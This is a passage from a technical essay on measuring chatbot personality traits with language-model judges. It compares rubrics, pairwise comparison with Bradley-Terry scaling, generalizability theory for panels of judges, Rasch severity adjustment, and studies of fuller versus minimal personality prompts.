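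Advocates answer that the builder should sample the trait's content more widely. For assertiveness, this could mean collecting incidents of recommending, disagreeing, refusing and asking direct questions, writing a short scale for each, and averaging the scales for which the reply contains evidence. A 20-item checklist has room for this. However, retranslation narrows coverage by dropping behavior that people assign to more than one trait. Bluntly telling a user that he is wrong may show both assertiveness and low agreeableness, so retranslation could remove it from the rubric even though it is one of the most common ways of being assertive.

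Wide sampling also doesn't determine how much each behavior should count. The Council notes that even a complete list of a job's tasks doesn't show which ones matter, and that measurement specialists long ago stopped accepting good coverage as enough to prove that a scale works. It describes a test the US military used to select bombardiers in the Second World War. High scorers did well in training, so the test looked sound, but a follow-up study found no correlation between test scores and success in hitting the target.

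A trait judge could pass the wrong test in the same way. If human raters use the same rubric as the judge, close agreement shows that the judge applies the rubric as people do, but both may miss what other readers would notice. The builder should also collect ratings from people who have seen only the name of the trait. If the judge agrees only with the raters who used the rubric, the problem is in the rubric, and a better judge model won't fix it.

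## The case for comparing texts in pairs

Advocates of pairwise comparison would have the judge choose between texts instead of scoring them. For example, the judge reads a chatbot's reply to a tenant next to another reply and chooses the more assertive one. Nobody has to define what a score of 4 means, and the prompt can be as short as "Which reply is more assertive?" A statistical model then uses many such choices to place every reply on a single scale.

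Pairwise comparison comes from early experiments on the senses. Jones and Davies (2023) explain in *Comparative judgement in education research* that people's estimates of a single object's weight vary, but people agree about which of two objects is heavier. Education researchers now use the method, which they call comparative judgment, to assess essays and other work that is hard to mark with a rubric.

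Advocates have two reasons to expect the same steadiness from a language model. A judge that scores every text a point too high does so for both texts in a pair, so the error doesn't affect its choice. The judge can also consider everything that readers mean by "assertive", including behavior that the author of a rubric forgot to list.

The psychological evidence for pairwise comparison is weaker than advocates suggest, according to *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022). Advocates often quote the psychologist Donald Laming's statement that all judgments are comparisons, but leave out that he also called these judgments "little better than ordinal". Early researchers also used material that people could take in almost at once, such as handwriting samples. Someone comparing two essays has to remember the first while reading the second, and may instead judge each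 against a personal standard. A language model has both texts in its prompt, so memory should matter less.

Comparative judgment also differs from ordinary marking in that several people usually read each essay and a statistical model combines their choices. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* discusses whether these features, rather than the act of comparing, explain the good results. A later section covers experiments in which language models both mark and compare texts.

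### How choices become distances

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), supposed that an observer's impression of a specimen varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value. The observer chooses A over B whenever the impression of A happens to be stronger. The distance between the two typical values is then

S_A − S_B = z √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B).

Here z is the point on the normal curve that matches how often the observer chooses A (0.67 for 75%), each σ is the standard deviation of impressions of that specimen, and r is the correlation between the two impressions within one comparison.

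Comparison can improve on scoring when an observer's impressions of the two texts are positively correlated. An observer in a generous mood thinks better of both texts, which makes the correlation, r, positive. If impressions of each text have a standard deviation of 10 points and r is .5, the difference between them also has a standard deviation of 10 points, compared with 14 if the impressions were uncorrelated. But an unusually good text can also make the other look worse, which makes r negative and exaggerates the difference, although Thurstone thought this effect was slight for complex material.

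The simplest version of the law assumes that r is zero and that impressions of every specimen vary equally. Thurstone recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling", yet comparative judgment relies on it today. The assumption of equal variation could fail for traits. A sarcastic "well done" may seem warm on one reading and cold on the next, so impressions of it vary more than impressions of a plain reply. If σ is 1 for both texts, a 75% choice rate means that they are 0.95 apart. If σ is 2 for one of them, the same rate means that they are 1.51 apart. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, in which both neighboring pairs are equally easy to tell apart even though one pair is farther apart than the other.

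### The Bradley-Terry model

Researchers now usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, which makes a similar assumption but has simpler mathematics. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Zermelo, which Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952. Each text has a positive strength γ, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths:

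P(A beats B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B).

A text with three times its opponent's strength therefore wins three times out of four. Dividing A's chance of winning by B's gives the odds, γ_A / γ_B. If u is the natural logarithm of γ, the logarithm of the odds is a simple difference:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = u_A − u_B.

The u values are the texts' positions on the trait scale. Suppose a judge finds reply A more assertive than reply B in 75% of comparisons, and B more assertive than C in 60%. The odds are 3 to 1 that A beats B and 1.5 to 1 that B beats C, so A is ln 3, or 1.10, above B, and B is ln 1.5, or 0.41, above C. That puts A about 1.50 above C, which gives odds of 4.5 to 1, so A should beat C in about 82% of comparisons. Thurstone's simplest version also predicts 82%.

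A builder can check this prediction by having the judge compare A with C. If A wins only 55% of the time, the three replies don't fit on one scale. Thurstone likewise wrote in *The Measurement of Value* that the unit of his own law is "frankly subjective" but that the law allows formal checks of consistency.

The worst case is a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. This could happen if the judge focused on refusals in one pair and on recommendations in another. Fang and colleagues note that no set of positions can reproduce a cycle. A hundred texts form 4,950 pairs, each with its own choice rate, and the model has to fit them all with 99 differences in position.

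To fit the model, software starts with trial positions and calculates the probability of every choice the judge made. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood:

L(u) = Π P(i beats j)^w_ij,

where w_ij is the number of times text i beat text j. The software adjusts the positions until the likelihood is as high as possible. At that point, the number of wins the model expects for each text equals the number it actually had.

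If every text faces the same opponents equally often, counting wins gives the same ranking as the model. The model matters more when some texts have had harder opponents. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* (Jones, 2025) reanalyzed published studies and found that raw scores lowered reliability and validity in about a fifth of cases.

The likelihood depends only on differences between positions. Replies at 1.50, 0.41 and 0 have the same choice probabilities as replies at 6.50, 5.41 and 5, so more comparisons cannot show which set is right. The software has to fix the zero point by convention, usually by making the positions add up to zero or by placing one chosen text at zero.

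### Order, ties and probabilities

A judge may favor whichever text comes first, so the builder should run each pair in both orders. Suppose the judge chooses A 88% of the time when A comes first and 55% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.99 and 0.20. If coming first adds a fixed amount to A's log-odds and coming second subtracts the same amount, averaging the two cancels the position effect and gives 1.10, or 75%. Averaging the percentages instead gives 71.5%, which slightly understates the difference between the texts. A builder can also add a term for position to the Bradley-Terry model, much as sports analysts add one for home advantage.

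Some researchers discard any pair on which the judge changes its choice when the order is reversed. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, did this when a judge compared the coherence of chatbot replies. The rule removes choices that depended on position, but it also removes evidence that two texts are close. Suppose the judge has no position bias and chooses text A over text B 75% of the time in each order, independently. A will win both comparisons 56% of the time, and B will win both 6% of the time. A therefore wins 90% of the remaining pairs, and the distance between the texts doubles from 1.10 to 2.20. Counting a split result as half a win for each text would keep A's win rate at 75%.

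Thurstone's law allows no "equal" judgments, and many studies force a choice, which can make a trait judge's results arbitrary. If one chatbot answers "Lima" and another answers "Madrid", neither reply shows any assertiveness, and the judge may choose based on the order of the replies. The builder can let the judge declare a tie and count it as half a win for each text, or use an extension of the comparison model that gives ties their own probability. Either way, a tie between two very assertive replies looks the same as a tie between two that show no assertiveness, so the judge should report "no evidence" separately.

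The builder can also use the judge's probabilities in place of votes, as the expected score does for ratings. If the judge puts .75 on "A" and .25 on "B", A receives three quarters of a win and B a quarter. But extreme probabilities can distort the scale. A probability of .99 implies a distance of 4.60 and .999 implies 6.91, so a change of less than one percentage point moves the texts more than two units further apart. Capping the probabilities at, say, .95 would limit the distortion.

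### Choosing the pairs

A set of n texts has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten texts have 45 pairs and 1,000 texts have 499,500, so most studies judge a small sample of the pairs. Jones and Davies give a common guideline of ten comparisons per text, or 10,000 for 1,000 texts. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) analyzed 101 datasets and found that ten per text was generally sufficient.

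The guideline comes from research with panels of assessors, so it may not hold for a single model. Comparing pairs also takes much more processing than scoring texts individually. Running 10,000 pairs in both orders takes 20,000 calls with two texts in each, so the model processes 40,000 texts, compared with 1,000 if it gave each text one absolute score.

The chosen pairs must connect all the texts. If no reply in one group is compared with any reply outside it, the software can move the whole group up or down without affecting the likelihood, so the group has no common scale with the rest. This happens easily when a builder compares only replies to the same user message. The builder can avoid it by also comparing some replies to different messages. Someone who only wants to rank chatbots can instead give each chatbot a single position and pool its results over all messages, as Chatbot Arena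 does with people's votes on answers.

Even when the comparisons connect all the texts, some estimates may be infinite. If a text wins every comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as its position moves up, so its estimated position is infinite. Fang and colleagues cite a result by Ford (1957) that a finite solution exists if and only if, however the texts are divided into two groups, some text in each group has beaten some text in the other. Penalizing extreme positions solves the problem. Using the judge's probabilities instead of just wins and losses also solves it, because the losing text always gets some fraction of a win.

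Close pairs are more informative than lopsided ones. The standard error of a text's position is

SE = 1 / √Σ p(1 − p),

where p is the text's chance of winning each of its comparisons. Twenty comparisons with evenly matched opponents give a standard error of 0.45. Twenty with opponents that the text beats 91% of the time give 0.78. Both figures are larger than the 0.41 that separates B from C in the example above, so a builder who needs to tell such replies apart will need far more comparisons.

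Adaptive designs exploit this by using the results so far to pick pairs that look close. Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, credits adaptive comparative judgment with "extremely reliable results". Much of that reliability can be an illusion, because researchers usually estimate it with a statistic called scale separation reliability:

SSR = (variance of positions − average squared standard error) / variance of positions.

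If the positions have a standard deviation of 1.5 and typical standard errors of 0.6, the SSR is (2.25 − 0.36) / 2.25, or .84. Anything that spreads the positions out raises the SSR. For example, if the standard deviation grew to 2.5 and the standard errors stayed the same, it would be .94.

Adaptive pairing can exaggerate the spread of positions because it preserves chance differences from early comparisons. A text that wins its first comparisons by luck is then paired mostly with other early winners, and seldom with the early losers that might have beaten it. The gap between the two groups therefore remains, and it raises the SSR as a real difference would. *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* reports simulations in which the SSR exceeded .8 even though the choices were random.

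An adaptive design also overstated reliability with real exam essays. The reported reliability was .97, but it fell to .84 when researchers corrected it using a subset of essays they had compared in every possible pairing. A non-adaptive design had a reported reliability of only .72, but its scores correlated slightly better with outside measures.

*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) finds that current penalties don't remove the bias that adaptive schedules cause. It also reports that concerns about inflated reliability led the company Digital Assess to make its scheduling less adaptive, and that No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped investigating an adaptive scheme of its own. Jones and Davies recommend random pairs, with the same number of comparisons for every text. A builder using language models has even less reason to risk adaptive scheduling, since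 extra comparisons cost less than they do with human assessors.

A better check on reliability is to divide the assessors into two groups at random, fit a scale to each group's choices and correlate the texts' positions on the two scales. If a single language model makes all the choices, the builder would divide the comparisons instead. A high correlation would then show only that the positions are repeatable.

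### Reference texts and a common scale

A Bradley-Terry scale has no natural zero. If the scores are set to add up to zero, a score of 0 means average for this set of texts. In a set of timid replies, the least timid would still get a positive score for assertiveness. A second set, scored separately, would also average 0, even if every reply in it were more assertive than every reply in the first.

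The size of a unit can differ too, because it depends on how consistently the judge chooses. If one judge prefers reply A to reply B 75% of the time and another does so 90% of the time, the replies are 1.10 apart on the first judge's scale and 2.20 apart on the second's.

The builder can restore a common scale by including some replies from the first study in every later one as fixed references. Suppose a reference reply had a position of 0.80 in the first study and −0.30 in the second. Adding 1.10 to every position in the second study puts it back at 0.80 and moves a new reply from 0.20 to 1.30. With two or more reference replies, the builder can also correct the unit by comparing the distances between them. If two were 1 apart in the first study and 2 apart in the second, the builder should halve all distances in the second.

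Using several references also helps the builder detect changes in the judge. If four of them need a shift of about 1.10 and a fifth needs 0.20, the judge has probably begun to treat the fifth differently, and the builder should leave it out. If all five need different shifts, the judge's interpretation of the trait has changed, as it might after a switch to a new model, and no single shift will put the two studies on the same scale.

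The references should cover the whole range of the trait, because a reference that a new reply beats 99% of the time provides very little information about where that reply falls. Using references also limits the number of comparisons. With ten references, each new reply needs ten comparisons, however many replies there are, and adding a reply later doesn't require repeating any earlier comparisons.

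A meaningful zero still requires human judgment. A builder could ask readers to pick a reply that seems neither assertive nor deferential, then set that reply's score to zero. A positive score would then mean that a reply was more assertive than the one readers considered neutral.

### Ranking traits instead of texts

Maiya and colleagues used comparisons for a different purpose. They trained three language models to adopt 11 personas, such as "loving" or "sarcastic", and wanted to see how the training changed each model's preferences among traits. A trial worked as follows:

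1. The researchers drew two traits at random from a list of 144, such as "pedantic" and "supportive".
2. They told the model to adopt one of them without revealing which, and gave it a real user's message to answer.
3. A judge, GLM 4.5 Air, read the reply and decided which of the two traits the model had adopted.
4. The chosen trait counted as the winner.

They calculated an Elo score for each trait from 25,000 such judgments. Elo, a rating system from chess, uses the same choice probabilities as the Bradley-Terry model in different units. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so the difference of 1.10 in the earlier example would be about 191 points. After each result, the winner gains points and the loser loses the same number, with larger changes for surprising results. Fang and colleagues describe this as fitting the Bradley-Terry model one comparison at a time.

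The method can reveal broad changes in character. The three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of .44 before training and .87 after training for the "loving" persona, so the rankings had become much more similar.

An Elo score for "warm" reflects how often a model chooses warmth over other traits, not how warm its replies are. If two chatbots choose warmth equally often over each alternative, their scores will be identical, even if one is mildly warm and the other effusive. The scores also depend on the competing traits. Each comparison moves points from the losing trait to the winning one, so the average never changes and a model can't gain on every trait at once. If training made a model's replies both warmer and funnier without changing which trait it chose, neither score would change.

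Instructing a chatbot to adopt one of two traits also makes the test less like ordinary trait expression. A chatbot may choose "poetic" over "technical" when it has to pick one, yet write plain prose without that instruction.

The judge can also distort the ranking. If it tends to call any polite reply "supportive", that trait will gain points whenever it appears. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model judges may introduce bias and circularity, and they recommend adding human raters and other judges. The risk is greater here because GLM 4.5 Air also wrote the example replies from which the models learned their personas. It may recognize a trait most easily when a model expresses it as GLM 4.5 Air would.

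A researcher who wants to know whether training made a model warmer should compare its replies to the same messages before and after training. The model would get no instruction about traits, and the judge would choose the warmer reply in each pair. Including fixed reference replies in the comparisons would also show how far the model had moved on a scale that other studies could use.

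## The case for many judges and repeated ratings

A trait judge may score the same reply differently if the builder changes the model, rewords the prompt or simply runs the judge again. Supporters of panels therefore treat each score as one sample from the many that the builder could have obtained. They would rather collect more scores than keep refining a prompt, whether it contains a rubric or asks for comparisons. They also care which scores they add, because a second run of the same model and a first run of another model may cost about the same but remove different errors.

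The statistics for using many judges and repeated ratings come from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book and Robert Brennan covered in a 2001 textbook. The Spearman-Brown formula puts all error into one term, but generalizability theory separates error by source, as Brennan explains in a teaching module, *Generalizability Theory* (1992). The builder of a scoring system can therefore calculate how much each kind of repetition would help.

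### Splitting up the variation

Suppose two judges score three replies for warmth from 0 to 100, and each judge scores every reply twice:

| Reply | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71, 73 | 60, 64 |
| 2 | 60, 56 | 37, 39 |
| 3 | 49, 51 | 52, 48 |

The scores vary for four reasons, and the theory gives each a variance component:

- **Text** is the variance of the replies' average scores over all the judges and runs the builder might have used. Reply 1 seems to be the warmest.
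- **Judge** is the variance due to some judges being stricter than others on all texts. Judge B scores 10 points lower than Judge A on average.
- **Text-by-judge** is the variance due to judges disagreeing about particular texts. Judge B is 20 points lower on reply 2 but no lower on reply 3, so the two judges rank those replies in opposite orders.
- **Residual** is whatever remains, such as the differences between two runs of the same judge on the same reply.

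An analysis of variance estimates these components from a larger table. It produces a mean square for each source, which includes some of the error from the sources below it, and the builder subtracts that error. Suppose 100 replies, four judges and two runs give mean squares of 3.90 for texts, 20.70 for judges, .70 for text-by-judge and .30 for the residual. The components are then:

- residual = .30
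- text-by-judge = (.70 − .30) / 2 = .20
- judge = (20.70 − .70) / (100 × 2) = .10
- text = (3.90 − .70) / (4 × 2) = .40

The first divisor is the number of runs. The other two are the number of scores in each judge's average and the number in each text's average.

With a single judge, the builder could not separate the text component from the text-by-judge component, because there would be no other judges' scores to show which preferences were peculiar to that judge. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, has a similar problem. It gives a formula for deciding whether an audit needs more runs, more models or both, but the components it reports come from a simpler analysis that treats each pairing of model and prompt as one unit. That analysis can show how much additional runs would help, but it can't separate the effect of the model from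 that of the prompt.

### Choosing how many judges and runs

Once the builder has the components, the next step is to predict the reliability of designs that nobody has tried yet. Averaging over k judges divides the judge and text-by-judge components by k. If each judge rates every text m times, the residual shrinks by a factor of km. The generalizability coefficient for ranking texts is

text / (text + text-by-judge / k + residual / km).

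The judge component is missing because strictness toward every text doesn't change their order. The coefficient for absolute levels, which Brennan calls the index of dependability, includes it:

text / (text + judge / k + text-by-judge / k + residual / km).

With the components above, the formulas give these values:

| Design | Ranking | Absolute levels |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | .44 | .40 |
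| One judge, three runs | .57 | .50 |
| One judge, unlimited runs | .67 | .57 |
| Three judges, one run each | .71 | .67 |
| Three judges, three runs each | .80 | .75 |

Three judges who each rate a text once give a more reliable score than one judge who rates it any number of times, because repeated runs do not reduce the text-by-judge component of the variance. The Spearman-Brown formula correctly predicts a reliability of .71 for three judges, but it predicts the same value for three runs of one judge, which is too high.

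If the residual were entirely sampling noise, which the expected score removes, three judges reporting expected scores would reach .86 for ranking.

A builder can also vary the wording of the prompt. If every judge gets the same set of wordings, the builder can estimate how much the wordings differ in average score, how much they change the order of the texts, and whether some judges react to them differently. Repeated runs with one wording can't provide these estimates. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge that always gives a text the same score as long as the wording stays the same. Repeating the measurement would suggest a reliability of 1.00. With three wordings, the average dependability for a single wording was .865. But three wordings are too few for a precise estimate, and the middle 90% of simulated studies ranged from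 .667 to .988.

A builder who skips this work and calculates reliability from how consistently one judge's marks on different checklist items go together may learn little about the judge. Zhu tried this with Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. The coefficient was .52 for both the model's marks and the correct marks, so a judge that made no mistakes would have received the same figure.

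All these coefficients also depend on which texts the builder chose. If the replies in the worked example were more alike, with a text component of .20 instead of .40, three judges would reach only .55 for ranking, even though their errors would be no larger. This makes universal cutoffs hard to defend. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, compare a judge's results across prompt wordings, which is a better design than repeating one prompt. They also regard reliability above .7 as acceptable and say that a low value suggests the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that the spread of the texts affects this figure too. Under that cutoff, the three judges in the worked example would pass with the original replies but fail with the more similar ones.

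### When the thing measured is a model

Many builders want to know which chatbot is warmest, and care about individual replies only as evidence. They are measuring the chatbot instead of the text, so its replies become a measurement condition, like the judges. Differences among one chatbot's replies then count as error, though they count as real differences when individual replies are being measured.

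Suppose the .40 for texts in the worked example consists of .10 for differences between chatbots and .30 for differences among replies by the same chatbot. The .20 for text-by-judge likewise splits into .05 for judges disagreeing about whole chatbots and .15 for their disagreements about particular replies. The residual is still .30. If the builder can afford 150 ratings per chatbot, there are several ways to spend them:

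| Use of 150 ratings per chatbot | Coefficient for ranking chatbots |
|---|---|
| One judge rates 150 replies | .65 |
| Three judges rate the same 50 replies | .80 |
| Three judges rate 50 different replies each | .82 |

With a single judge, collecting more replies doesn't raise the coefficient much. Even with unlimited replies, it would only approach .10 / (.10 + .05), or .67, because the judge would still favor some chatbots more than other judges do. Dividing the replies among the three judges works best because it samples more of each chatbot's behavior while still using all three judges. Every chatbot needs the same mix of judges, or one may look warmer because its judges were more lenient.

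Whether to collect more replies or use more judges depends on how much each contributes to the variation in scores. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* gives an example in which human raters hardly differed but students' results varied greatly from task to task. Ten tasks with one rater gave a coefficient of .82, while five tasks with three raters gave .73, even though the second design took 15 ratings per student and the first took ten. Similarly, if a chatbot's warmth depends heavily on the user's message, the remedy would be to collect replies to more messages.

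Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, derive a similar formula for the uncertainty in one model's average score. With n user messages, m replies to each, and K judges drawn from a panel of N, the variance is

message / n + reply / nm + residual / nmK + (judge / K) × (N − K) / (N − 1).

The last term contains neither n nor m, so adding messages and replies doesn't reduce it. It disappears when the builder uses the whole panel. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues recommend rotating the replies among the judges, so that each reply needs only one rating but every judge contributes equally. The last row of the table above shows the same idea.

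One test of rotating between judges used five models that both answered the questions in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and judged the answers. A judge picked at random disagreed with the full panel about the best model in roughly half of the trials, whether it made five or 50 ratings per question. With rotation, the disagreement fell to 20% at five ratings and 0.2% at 50. These figures treat the panel's average as the right answer, so they show that rotation can reproduce the panel's decision without collecting all of its ratings, but not whether people would agree with that decision. On MindEval, a test of mental-health support, a single judge disagreed with the panel only 20% of the time, so rotation could help less there.

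### Combining the panel's scores

The simplest way to combine scores is to take their mean, which the formulas above assume. The mean uses all the information in the scores, but one extreme score can move it a long way. If three judges give a reply 70, 75 and 20 for warmth, the mean is 55, although no judge gave a score near that.

The median of those scores is 70. Using the median protects the result against a judge that misread the instructions or took sarcasm literally. However, when errors are normally distributed, the median of three scores is only about as precise as the mean of 2.2 scores. The median also produces many ties on a five-point scale, because the median of three whole numbers is always a whole number.

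Judges may also differ in how much of the scale they use. Suppose Judge A's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and Judge B's have a standard deviation of 25. Judge A gives two replies 72 and 62, and Judge B gives them 40 and 60. The second reply has the higher mean, 61 to 56, because Judge B's scores are more spread out. If the builder first standardizes the scores, by subtracting each judge's average and dividing by its standard deviation, the first reply wins, because it leads by 2 standard deviations on Judge A's scores and trails by only 0.8 on Judge B's.

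Standardizing can make scores less reliable if a judge gives nearly every text the same score, because it magnifies small random differences in that judge's scores. The builder should standardize over all the chatbots' replies together, because standardizing each chatbot's replies separately would give every chatbot an average of zero.

Standardizing also removes the scores' absolute level, but this may matter little if the judges' levels were wrong anyway. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) compared judges' ratings of chatbot replies with those of three people trained in psychiatry, after averaging each chatbot's scores over 1,000 conversations. For empathy, GPT-4o's intraclass correlation with the human ratings was .84 for consistency but only .29 for absolute agreement, because its scores were 0.8 points above the human ratings on a five-point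 scale. The .84 is itself uncertain (95% interval .33 to .89) because there were only nine chatbots. A builder with human ratings like these could subtract each judge's average error instead of standardizing, which would keep the scores on the human scale.

Weighting gives better judges more influence. Suppose two judges make independent errors, one with a variance of .20 and the other with a variance of .60. A plain average has an error variance of .20, which is no better than using the first judge alone. Giving the better judge three times the weight reduces the variance to .15. But the builder has to learn the weights from texts that people have rated, and with only a few dozen texts the weights may mostly reflect luck. Weighting judges by how well they agree with the rest of the panel avoids the need for human ratings, but it gives more weight to judges who share the panel's common mistakes.

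### The 2024 proposal for juries of small models

The best-known early argument for panels was partly about cost. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing GPT-4, then the usual judge, with three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The researchers hoped that using models from different companies would also reduce the effect of each model's bias toward its own writing. The judges decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer, and the researchers combined the verdicts by vote. In a separate test on conversations, they averaged the judges' scores, which ran from 1 to 5.

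The panel agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did on all three sets of single-step questions. On Natural Questions, for instance, Cohen's kappa was .763 for the panel and .627 for GPT-4. The panel also cost one-seventh to one-eighth as much.

These results give weaker support to panels as such than the title suggests. Each of the three small models beat GPT-4 on Natural Questions by itself, and the panel's kappa was only .014 higher than that of its best member. On HotpotQA, Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel. GPT-4's kappa also depended heavily on the prompt, ranging from .518 to .725 across six versions. The best version included an instruction not to overthink, which removed most of the panel's lead. This could be a reason to average over wordings, or evidence that a better prompt can provide much of a panel's benefit. Matching facts to a reference also leaves less room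 for interpretation than rating warmth, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest here.

### Adjusting for each judge's severity

Generalizability theory estimates how much judges differ in severity. A many-facet Rasch model estimates the severity of each judge and adjusts the texts' scores for it. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies such a model to ratings of summaries, with separate fits for human and language-model raters. For neighboring scores c and c + 1, it is

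ln[P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c,

where θ is the text's position on the scale, ρ the judge's severity, δ the difficulty of scoring high on the quality being rated, and τ_c the difficulty of moving from c to c + 1. Like the Bradley-Terry model, it turns differences in position into log-odds. Suppose a reply has a position of 1.2, δ is zero and the step from 3 to 4 has a difficulty of 0.7. For a lenient judge with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds are 1.0, so a 4 is 2.7 times as likely as a 3. For a strict judge with a severity of 0.5, the two scores are equally likely.

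A model that accounts for each judge's severity is useful when judges rate different texts, as they do in a rotation. A plain average would favor replies that happened to go to lenient judges. The judges' ratings must overlap enough to put their severities on a common scale.

Adjusting for severity doesn't remove disagreements about particular texts. In the worked example, knowing each judge's severity perfectly would raise the coefficient for absolute levels from .67 to .71, the same as for ranking. The standard model also assumes that all judges are equally consistent, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic, and newer versions drop that assumption. Followers of the Rasch tradition prefer to keep the simple model and investigate where it fits poorly. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which uses a Rasch model to study ratings of hate speech,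 treats poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the trait. For a panel of trait judges, that could mean finding out why one language model rates apologies as warm and the others don't.

### A sample of judges from what population?

The coefficients describe how well scores would hold up with other judges, wordings and runs drawn from the same population. The builder decides what that population is, and the choice can change the coefficients a lot. A builder who will only ever use one judge can treat its peculiar preferences as part of what the scores measure. In the worked example, three runs of that judge then have a coefficient of (.40 + .20) / (.40 + .20 + .10), or .86, instead of .57. The .86 describes how consistently this judge would rank the texts if it scored them again, while the .57 describes how well its ranking would hold for judges in general. Brennan gives a similar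 example for writing tests, in which the coefficient rises from .74 to .88 if the essay topics will never change.

A panel is seldom a random sample, because its builders choose from the models that a few companies sell and tend to write similar prompts. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats its three families of prompts as a sample of the strategies in common use, but three hand-picked families are weak evidence about the rest. If the aim is to predict what readers will think of a reply, the relevant population is people, and no panel of language models can represent them by sampling alone.

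Averaging also helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models were equivalent to about two independent ones on a task unrelated to traits (discussed in a later section). The formulas include variance from shared errors in the text component. If every judge mistakes length for warmth, for example, the whole panel gives long replies higher scores. Suppose this bias accounts for .10 of the .40 text component in the worked example. Three judges would still have a coefficient of .71 for ranking, but warmth would explain only .30 / .57, or 53%, of the variance in their average scores.

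## Whether fuller rubrics and examples help

Defenders of short prompts predict that a capable model will score texts much the same whether or not the prompt describes the trait. Advocates of anchored rubrics predict that a fuller prompt will make scores more repeatable and closer to human ratings. A longer prompt can also change how often the judge gives a usable answer, or raise or lower all its scores. Because a judge can improve in one of these ways and get worse in another, a claim that a longer prompt helped means little unless it specifies what improved.

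### A minimal prompt against an enriched one

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, ran the most direct test on personality. They gave five models texts from three collections: 2,467 stream-of-consciousness essays, the merged Facebook updates of about 250 users, and 14,221 Reddit posts with a median length of 25 words. The models judged whether each Big Five trait was present (1) or absent (0).

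The minimal prompt named the trait and asked for a single digit. The enriched prompt added a textbook description of the trait, behaviors typical of its facets, and lists of adjectives for people who have the trait or lack it. GPT-4 received only a minimal prompt, to save time and money, so the comparison covers four small open models: Phi-3, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral.

The clearest gain was in valid output. With the minimal prompt, Phi-3 failed to give a usable 0 or 1 for 80% to 85% of the essays, depending on the trait. With the enriched prompt, it never failed. For Llama, however, the number of Reddit posts on which it failed at least once rose from 85 to 445. The researchers' software couldn't restrict the models to answering 0 or 1. Builders whose software can do this have less need for a longer prompt to get valid answers.

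The enriched prompt also made the judges more likely to label a trait "present". It nearly always raised recall for texts labeled "present" and lowered it for texts labeled "absent". This shift may not make a judge more accurate. Suppose 50 of 100 texts show a trait, and a judge correctly labels 20 of those "present" and 35 of the others "absent", for 55 correct labels. If a longer prompt makes it choose "present" more often, it might correctly label 35 of the first group and 20 of the second, which is still 55 correct labels.

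The wording may have contributed to this bias. Di Cursi and colleagues' printed template lists facet behaviors that should lead to a 1 but none that should lead to a 0. A judge given a long list of ways to show a trait will probably find something in the text that matches.

The push toward "present" helped when a judge had given that answer too rarely. Mistral had rarely marked agreeableness as present in the Facebook updates, and the enriched prompt gave it the most balanced result of all, with an F1 (precision and recall combined in one number) of about .6 for both answers. But only seven of the 60 tests with the enriched prompt reached an F1 of .5 for both answers, compared with six of the 75 with the minimal prompt. Tossing a coin would reach .5 if half the texts had the trait, so most of these judges were poor with either prompt.

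We can't tell from this study which of the three ingredients mattered. The enriched prompt also told the model that it was an expert and asked about the "style" of the text, while the minimal prompt asked about its content. The researchers discarded invalid answers before calculating accuracy, so Phi-3's minimal-prompt results on the essays come from at most a fifth of the texts.

The labels are a bigger problem. They came from the writers' questionnaire scores, which the researchers or earlier users of the data had split into two categories, and a 25-word Reddit post may show little of its writer's personality. The study therefore gives good evidence about valid output and bias in small models, but little about how well those models agree with readers.

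### Earlier comparisons of personality prompts

According to Di Cursi and colleagues, Ganesan and colleagues tested similar prompt material on GPT-3 in 2023. They separately tried textbook descriptions, word lists and questionnaire items for classifying Facebook users. F1 ranged from about .3 to .56. A conventional regression model did better than GPT-3 except in some cases where the prompt contained questionnaire items.

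Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, tested a stronger model, GPT-4o, and asked it for scores on an eleven-point scale. They added one of five descriptions to a prompt that named the traits: a 44-item questionnaire, a 10-item questionnaire, 100 adjectives, another list of descriptive words, or six facets for each trait. Adding four of the five barely changed the results.

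The facets helped slightly at best. Across 2,347 essays, the average correlation with self-reports was .27 with or without them. For 294 Twitter users, it rose from .13 to .16, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The facets didn't correct the level of the scores much either. On a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, the essay writers rated their own neuroticism −0.01 on average. GPT-4o rated it 0.38 without the facets and 0.34 with them.

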